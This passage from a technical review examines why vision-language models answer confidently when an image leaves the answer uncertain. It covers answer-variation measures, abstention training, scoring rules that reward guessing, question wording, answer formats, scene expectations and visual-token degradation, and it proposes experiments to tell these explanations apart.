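Ten replies of "pouch" give an entropy of 0. Five of "pouch", three of "bag" and two of "pocket" give 1.03.

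Wang and Nalisnick found that when models caption an image repeatedly, the captions vary more if the image is ambiguous. But Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that variation between repeated answers to the same question understates visual ambiguity. They took ambiguous images from the VILP benchmark and kept the questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly. For each image, they converted the visual tokens into probabilities over words and measured how spread out those probabilities were. Repeated answers varied when the probabilities were spread out, but the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer when they were concentrated on a few words.

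These findings are compatible. Suppose, using invented figures, that repeated captions vary for 40 of 100 ambiguous images and 10 of 100 clear ones. Captions of ambiguous images are then more varied on average, as Wang and Nalisnick found, but the captions for 60 of the ambiguous images do not vary. Variation would therefore be evidence that an image is ambiguous, but a lack of variation would be only weak evidence that it is clear.

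The type of request may also affect how much a model's responses vary. Captions can differ in what they mention, while a question such as "What is this?" often gets a reply of one or two words. Captions can also agree because they all avoid the ambiguity, as LLaVA's did for one Necker cube.

Ta and colleagues propose altering the image slightly before each answer but keeping the question the same. This made the answers vary even for images on which the model had kept repeating one wrong answer. To measure uncertainty, they group the answers by meaning, then add up the differences in meaning between the groups, giving larger groups more weight. They report that this measure estimated uncertainty better than existing methods across five models and five benchmarks.

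The researchers did not reword the question because rewording can outweigh the effect of the image. In one test, they combined several wordings of each question with several altered versions of the image and grouped the answers by meaning. For Qwen2.5-VL, an average of 54.3 per cent of the answers in a group came from the group's most common question wording, compared with 38.8 per cent from its most common image version, so the answers depended more on the wording than on the version of the image. For Gemma 3 the difference was small, at 37.4 and 34.6 per cent.

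The method is useful for showing that a model's answer is fragile, but a fragile answer does not necessarily mean that the model registered doubt. A slight change to the image may switch the model from one confident interpretation to another. In that case, the hidden states for the original image might contain little sign of the alternative, and the variation would come from comparing several images.

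### Making the model decide first

If a model's hidden states separate answerable from unanswerable questions, training might teach the model to act on the difference. In Rep2Act, He and Chen's method for this, the model's decision is a single letter, A for answer or U for unanswerable, and the reasoning and reply that follow depend on it.

The decision combines two estimates. A small classifier reads hidden states from the later layers and gives a probability that the question is answerable, $P_H$. The model's own scores for the letters A and U give another, $P_V$. Rep2Act takes a weighted average:

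$$P = \alpha P_H + (1-\alpha)P_V$$

Here $\alpha$, the weight on the classifier, is 0.5 for the 3B model. If the classifier gives 0.3 and the letters give 0.6, the average is 0.45, which is below 0.5, so the program inserts U and the model then explains what is missing.

Training adds two features to the usual practice on example replies. One penalises the model unless the correct letter outscores the other by a set margin. The other makes the correct explanation more likely after the right letter than after the wrong one, so that the model doesn't write U and then answer anyway. The 3B model chose correctly between answering and abstaining 86.33 per cent of the time with both features, compared with 73.00 per cent without either.

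The untrained 3B model had scored 56.67 per cent. Training improved this result but also led the model to decline some questions it should have answered. The share of answerable questions it attempted fell from 100 per cent to 86.67 per cent.

Most of the gain at the time of the reply came from training the model's output directly, so the gains don't show that the models already had the right decision in their hidden states. When He and Chen tested the two estimates separately, the 3B model's letter scores alone gave the right decision 86.33 per cent of the time, and adding the hidden-state classifier raised this only to 87.33 per cent. For the 7B model, the classifier added nothing to the 88.33 per cent from the letter scores. However, the training may have taught the output to draw on the same hidden-state information that the classifier uses.

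The counting results also suggest that the 3B model learned to do more than act on judgements it would already have given if asked. Before training, it abstained on none of the unanswerable counting questions, though it recognised 43 per cent of them as unanswerable when asked about the evidence. After training, it abstained on 75 per cent.

Outside VAD-R, the gains were small, but He and Chen report that the trained 3B model had an F1 score of 53.3 with TUBench's official prompts, against 52.2 for GPT-4o. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model catches with the share of its abstentions that are correct. A program that called every question unanswerable would score about 65, so the narrow lead over GPT-4o does little to show that the model had learned to recognise missing evidence in general.

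## Why do models give definitive answers?

Researchers have offered at least five reasons why vision-language models give definite answers even when the image leaves the answer uncertain. Training that rewards answering could explain confidence in both descriptions and answers to plain questions, though the evidence for it in these models is indirect. The wording of a question and the required reply format can explain confidence only in direct answers. Expectations about typical scenes help explain where false details come from, but not why models state them without hedging. If the image has little influence on the reply, that could contribute to both kinds of confidence, but it can't explain why replies depend so much on the request.

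Most of the direct questions in this section are about content. The exceptions are He and Chen's answerability questions and a text-only study's questions about whether a given question is ambiguous.

### Rewards for answering

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models guess because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the invented example of the covered shop sign, the model's best guess was Bakery, with a probability of 0.40, so guessing earns 0.40 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Under this scoring, even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

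A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a model is right with probability $p$ and a wrong answer costs $k$ points, answering earns on average

$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is above zero only if $p > k/(1+k)$.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays | Average score for "Bakery" at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.40 |
| 0.5 | 33% | +0.10 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.40 |
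| 9 | 90% | −5.00 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the threshold in the prompt. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, a test would deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 per cent, but its own formula gives 3.)

The scoring rule can also change which model looks better. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have a 40 per cent chance of guessing each of the others. A model that abstains on the other 30 scores 70, while one that always guesses scores 82 on average. If the test deducts a point for each wrong answer, the guessing model's average drops to 64. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular evaluations, mainly of text models, and found that nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but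 its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains some false claims.

A test affects a model's behaviour only if developers use its scores, or similar ones, to train or select models. Test scoring also doesn't directly explain why models guess when the image doesn't contain the answer, because a guess about a fully hidden sign, for example, is hardly ever right and so scores about as little as abstaining. Models would have to pick up the habit of guessing from hard but answerable questions and then carry it over to unanswerable ones.

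For direct questions, this explanation predicts the large gap between plain and answerability questions. A model gets no credit for replying "I can't tell" to "What name is on the sign?", but "no" is a correct answer to "Does this image show enough to read the name?" He and Chen suggest much the same cause for the gap in their results. They hypothesize, but did not test, that instruction tuning and preference training reward replies with content, which makes a model likely to answer even when its hidden states indicate that evidence is missing.

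The prediction is less obvious for descriptions, because a model can leave out a doubtful object instead of abstaining. Suppose a scorer adds a point for each object that is really there, subtracts one for each that isn't, and ignores hedges, as CHAIR does. Mentioning an object with a 60 per cent chance of being there scores 0.2 points on average, whether the model writes "a dog" or "possibly a dog". At 40 per cent, both versions lose 0.2 points on average, so omission is better. Since hedging never scores higher than the better of stating the object flatly and omitting it, this kind of scoring would lead to flat statements and omissions. That is consistent with how rarely models hedge, but not with their tendency to describe objects that they deny when asked, unless training also rewards detail for its own sake.

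Human preferences could also push models toward definitive answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference from the annotators' choices. But the people who compared captions for Chan and colleagues more often judged the hedged version to be correct, and slightly more often found it helpful. Reinforcement learning doesn't always remove hedges either, since it nearly doubled the use of "appears" in the X-ray reports that Chen and colleagues studied.

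### What training on "I don't know" changes

If training makes models answer too readily, different training should make them abstain more. Chandu and colleagues tested this with *Certainly Uncertain*, a collection of about 178,000 questions, half of which call for some version of "I don't know". For some questions, they erased an object from a photograph and filled the gap with plausible background. GPT-4V then wrote a question that a viewer could answer from the original photograph but not from the edited one. GPT-4 wrote other questions from detailed captions written by people.

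Chandu and colleagues trained models in three ways, including by having them imitate example replies and by preference optimisation, where a model learns to favour the better of two replies. They tested the models on seven datasets. Training on the example replies improved results on unseen questions from the collection and on existing tests of refusal, and it reduced hallucination and calibration error. Performance on ordinary visual questions stayed about the same, so a large rise in false abstention is unlikely. The researchers found this training more effective than withholding low-probability answers, though it takes more computing power.

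The improvement shows that models can learn from examples to abstain, just as training on AQuA and ClearVQA taught them to list answers and ask for clarification. It doesn't prove that reward caused the original behaviour. Another possible cause, which Chandu and colleagues mention, is that most image captions on the internet describe what is definitely there. A model that only imitates such captions would sound certain even if nobody had rewarded it for guessing.

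They also found that GPT-4V failed on uncertain questions that it or GPT-4 had written. They compare this to other cases where a model can produce something it doesn't understand. But the model that wrote the questions had an advantage, because it received either a caption or both versions of the photograph. When GPT-4V later had to answer from the edited photograph alone, nothing indicated that an object had been removed.

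### Questions that presuppose an answer

The question "What name is on the shop sign?" presupposes that the sign has a name on it and suggests that the name is legible. A model that answers as if both were true will give a name. The request "Describe this image" presupposes no particular object, so if this explanation is right, models should invent less in descriptions than in answers to plain questions.

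The gap between plain and answerability questions fits this account as well as it fits the reward account, because an answerability question explicitly raises the possibility that the evidence is missing. The results for descriptions don't fit this account, because models invent objects before anyone asks about them, so a presupposition in a question can't be the cause. When later asked questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?", models deny about half of the objects they invented.

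Two results for plain questions also fit this explanation poorly. "Where is the dog?" presupposes a dog at least as strongly as "How many dogs are there?", yet in He and Chen's study, models abstained far more often on location questions than on counting questions. Under the standard prompt, the models that Pramono and colleagues tested rejected faulty questions more often than they noticed missing visual evidence. If models simply accepted whatever a question presupposed, they should have done worse on the faulty questions.

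Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, come closer to a controlled test of wording. They took 540 images with existing questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. These included rewrites of the original question and questions written from the image alone. All eleven models did worst on those written from the image alone. The accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, fell from 69.3 per cent on the original questions to 42.0 per cent on these.

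But the new questions also covered different and harder things, and human reviewers corrected 42.8 per cent of the answers supplied with the hardest set. The study measures how often models answer correctly, not how often they abstain, so it does not establish the effect of presupposition. A cleaner test would compare "What name is on the sign?" with "What name, if any, can you read on the sign?" on the same photographs.

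### Formats with no room for doubt

If models give definitive answers mainly because of forced choice and similar question formats, they should often express uncertainty when they describe an image freely.

Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, tested the effect of letting models decline to answer. They asked models to sort 1,000 photographs into ten categories and added increasing amounts of noise to the images. Without the option to decline, accuracy fell as the noise increased. They then told the models to reply "unknown" if an image was too ambiguous to classify with confidence. The models replied "unknown" more often as the noise increased, and their accuracy on the remaining images was much higher.

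Wang and Nalisnick showed several models a noisy picture of a cat. The older and smaller models chose labels such as "dog" and "automobile", while Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-4o mini replied that none of the categories applied, although the prompt hadn't offered that answer. When the prompt allowed them to reply "unknown", all of the models did.

The required format may even affect the evidence a model reports. Wang and Nalisnick gave a small Qwen model a picture of random lines and asked whether the heart trace was normal or abnormal. The model replied that it was normal and that the usual waves were "present and consistent with each other". When the prompt also allowed "unknown", the model said that the picture didn't look like a heart trace. This is one example, but it shows that a model can invent observations to support an answer the format requires and drop them once it has another option.

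Letting a model decline to answer doesn't help if the model can't recognise when it should. This option worked well for everyday photographs but not for classifying galaxies, where Wang and Nalisnick think the models lacked the necessary knowledge. Most of the models in *Seeing without Looking* also ignored an "unknown" option on damaged photographs. More importantly, models answer confidently even when the format allows any reply, as in open descriptions and He and Chen's plain questions. Restrictive formats probably make unwarranted confidence worse in tests and applications that use them, but they can't be its main cause elsewhere.

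### Expectations about typical scenes

Most kitchens have a sink, and most baseball players in the field wear a glove. A model that has learned these patterns could fill a gap in the image with whatever usually belongs there. If models do this, their descriptions and answers should both wrongly include objects that suit the scene but aren't visible in it.

The results for covered objects partly support this. When *Seeing without Looking* blacked out only the area inside an object's outline, models still answered "yes" for 67 to 94 per cent of objects, compared with 44 to 84 per cent when a box also hid some of the surroundings. The difference may come from the additional visible surroundings or from the outline, since a glove-shaped black patch at the end of an arm is fairly good evidence of a glove.

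A model's own words could also create expectations. Once a model has written "The kitchen has a stove, a refrigerator and", it is likely to name another appliance whether or not the photograph shows one. Wang and Lai tested this by asking LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B twice about each object the models had mentioned in their descriptions. One prompt contained only the image and the question "Is there a X in this image?" The other also contained the original request and the description up to that object.

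Including the description raised the share of "yes" answers for invented objects by only 5.8 to 9.5 percentage points, and changed the share for real objects by at most 2 points. Of the "no" answers that models gave for invented objects when given only the image and the question, 14 to 24 per cent changed to "yes" when the description was included. Wang and Lai conclude that the earlier text is not the main reason models mention objects they would deny if asked.

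They also point out that the test doesn't change how the model writes the description, and that adding the description changes both the content and the form of the conversation. The question may prompt a check that the model doesn't make mid-sentence. Because the photograph was included both times, the test can't measure expectations that come from the visible scene.

Wang and Lai also found that, averaged over two sets of photographs, invented objects made up about 3 to 8 per cent of mentions in the first third of a description and 21 to 41 per cent in the last third, depending on the model. This could be an effect of earlier text, with the models relying more on their own words as they go on. But the models might also describe the large, obvious objects first and turn to small or unclear ones later.

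The separate questions support the second reading. The models were worse at telling real objects from invented ones when the objects came from the end of a description, even though they saw none of the description when answering. At one fixed cut-off for the probability of "yes", Wang and Lai's system would have wrongly rejected 5 to 18 per cent of the real objects in the first fifth of a description and 30 to 50 per cent of those in the last fifth. The earlier text can't have caused this, so the later objects must have been harder to judge.

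Scene expectations explain why a model says a fielder is wearing a glove when his left hand is hidden, but something else must explain why it doesn't hedge. A person with the same view may also reasonably infer a glove, and can say "He is probably wearing a glove."

### Weak influence of the image

If the image has little effect on what a model writes, damaging the image should barely change its descriptions or answers. One experiment in *Seeing without Looking* randomly removed three quarters of the visual tokens before they reached the language model. Accuracy on questions about whether objects were present fell by only about 3 per cent for Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. As the paper acknowledges, the models lost less than three quarters of the visual evidence, because the vision encoder had already mixed information from different parts of the image.

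The same study looked for a cause inside the vision encoder. It divided each image into a grid of four by four blocks and compared the visual tokens at every layer. In the early layers, tokens from the same block were more alike than tokens from different blocks. By layer 23 the difference had almost disappeared. When the researchers sorted the tokens into 16 groups by similarity, the groups matched regions of the image best near layer 7, and the match steadily worsened after that.

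They also calculated the effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the tokens spread over. If $\bar{\sigma}_j$ is the share of the total spread that lies in direction $j$, measured by singular values, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_j \bar{\sigma}_j \ln \bar{\sigma}_j\right)$$

This stayed high for the first 12 layers and then dropped sharply. *Seeing without Looking* suggests that these results may explain why models rely so little on local detail.

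However, tokens can look alike by these measures and still carry different information. For example, two tokens with the values (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and an effective rank of about 1.4 out of a possible 2. They can still be distinguished by their second value, and later layers could use similarly small differences to distinguish real tokens. A more direct test would be to train a probe at each layer to read a small detail, such as the first letter on a sign, and check whether its accuracy falls along with the effective rank.

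When Singla and colleagues removed the image for six open models, accuracy on the original questions fell from 40–69 per cent to 5–9 per cent. The models were therefore getting most of their right answers from the image, but accuracy doesn't show whether they guessed or abstained when it was missing.

*Seeing without Looking* also found that evidence could weaken a model's preference for an answer without changing the answer. It measured the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities of "yes" and "no". If this difference falls from 4 to 1 when a box covers the glove, the odds of "yes" drop from about 55:1 to less than 3:1, but "yes" is still the most likely answer. Covering or replacing an object generally reduced the preference for "yes", but the answer a user would have seen often stayed the same.

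In He and Chen's study, open models recognised most of the unanswerable questions when asked about the evidence, but seldom abstained when asked to answer the same questions. In most of those cases, the model had enough information about the image to make the right judgement, so poor visual information can't explain why replies depend so much on the request.

Some visual information might fade while a model writes a long description. Wang and Lai found signs of this in the hidden states of all four models they examined, but the amount of fading poorly predicted which objects the models invented. For Qwen3-VL-8B on COCO photographs, its AUROC was 0.51, about the same as chance. For LLaVA-1.5-7B it was 0.72, but mainly because fading and invention both increase towards the end of a description. Among objects at a similar point in the description, fading hardly distinguished real ones from invented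 ones.

### The same pattern without images

If the main cause were visual, text-only models should not show the same gap between recognising a problem and mentioning it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten text models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Each model answered the questions and, separately, judged whether each question was ambiguous.

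Most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous. When asked the questions themselves, they typically answered more than 95 per cent of them. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on no more than about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. The models are fairly old, and the task was to give answers, which may have discouraged clarifying questions.

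The judgements were also less accurate than the 60 to 80 per cent figure implies, because many models called clear questions ambiguous too. Without background text, several recognised fewer than half of the clear questions as clear. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognising around 90 per cent of the clear questions but only 15 to 27 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Part of the gap therefore arises because models are more inclined to report a problem when the request mentions one, as with He and Chen's answerability questions.

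Su and Cardie blame rewards that favour useful-looking answers, but like He and Chen, they didn't test this. Their accuracy figures at least show that guessing would score better than asking a clarifying question, which would have scored zero. Without background text, the models' answers to ambiguous questions were right about 46 per cent of the time.

Adding relevant passages from Wikipedia raised this to about 55 per cent and made the models ask for clarification even less often, without helping them recognise ambiguity. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages signal that a question has an answer. A photograph supplied with a question might have a similar effect, even when the relevant part is blurred or hidden.

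Given these results, weak vision is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But an ambiguous question about a film differs from a sign behind a car, so the two gaps could have partly different causes.

### How to separate the explanations

| Explanation | Could it cause confident answers? | Could it cause confident descriptions? | Change that should increase expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for answering | Yes | Yes, if training rewards detail or ignores hedges | Retrain the model with credit for justified doubt |
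| Presupposition | Yes | No | Ask "What name, if any, can you read?" |
| Restrictive format | Yes, where one applies | No | Allow free text |
| Typical scenes | Yes, but not the lack of a hedge | Yes, but not the lack of a hedge | Put the hidden object in an unusual setting |
| Weak influence of the image | Yes | Yes | Enlarge the part where the evidence is missing |

The last four changes need no training, and researchers could make all of them on the same matched pairs of images and compare the effects on J. For example, enlarging the car and the covered sign adds no letters but makes the gap harder to miss. If that produces much more doubt, weak visual influence is part of the problem.

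Testing whether rewards lead models to give definitive answers would require two copies of one model. Both would be trained on direct questions about the same images, some of which don't contain the answer. One copy would earn a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. The other would be scored the same way, except that it would lose three points for a wrong answer. Researchers would then ask both copies to describe images freely, a task not included in this training.

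If the copy with the penalty hedged doubtful objects more often in its descriptions, a single cause could explain models' confidence in both answers and descriptions. If it only abstained more on questions, or left more objects out of its descriptions, researchers would need to test the rewards for descriptions separately, by rewarding a justified hedge more than a flat claim or leaving the object out. To find out whether rewards shaped an existing model, they would also have to compare its replies before and after preference training. If the model already sounded certain before that training, it probably learned to do so from the captions and other text it imitated.
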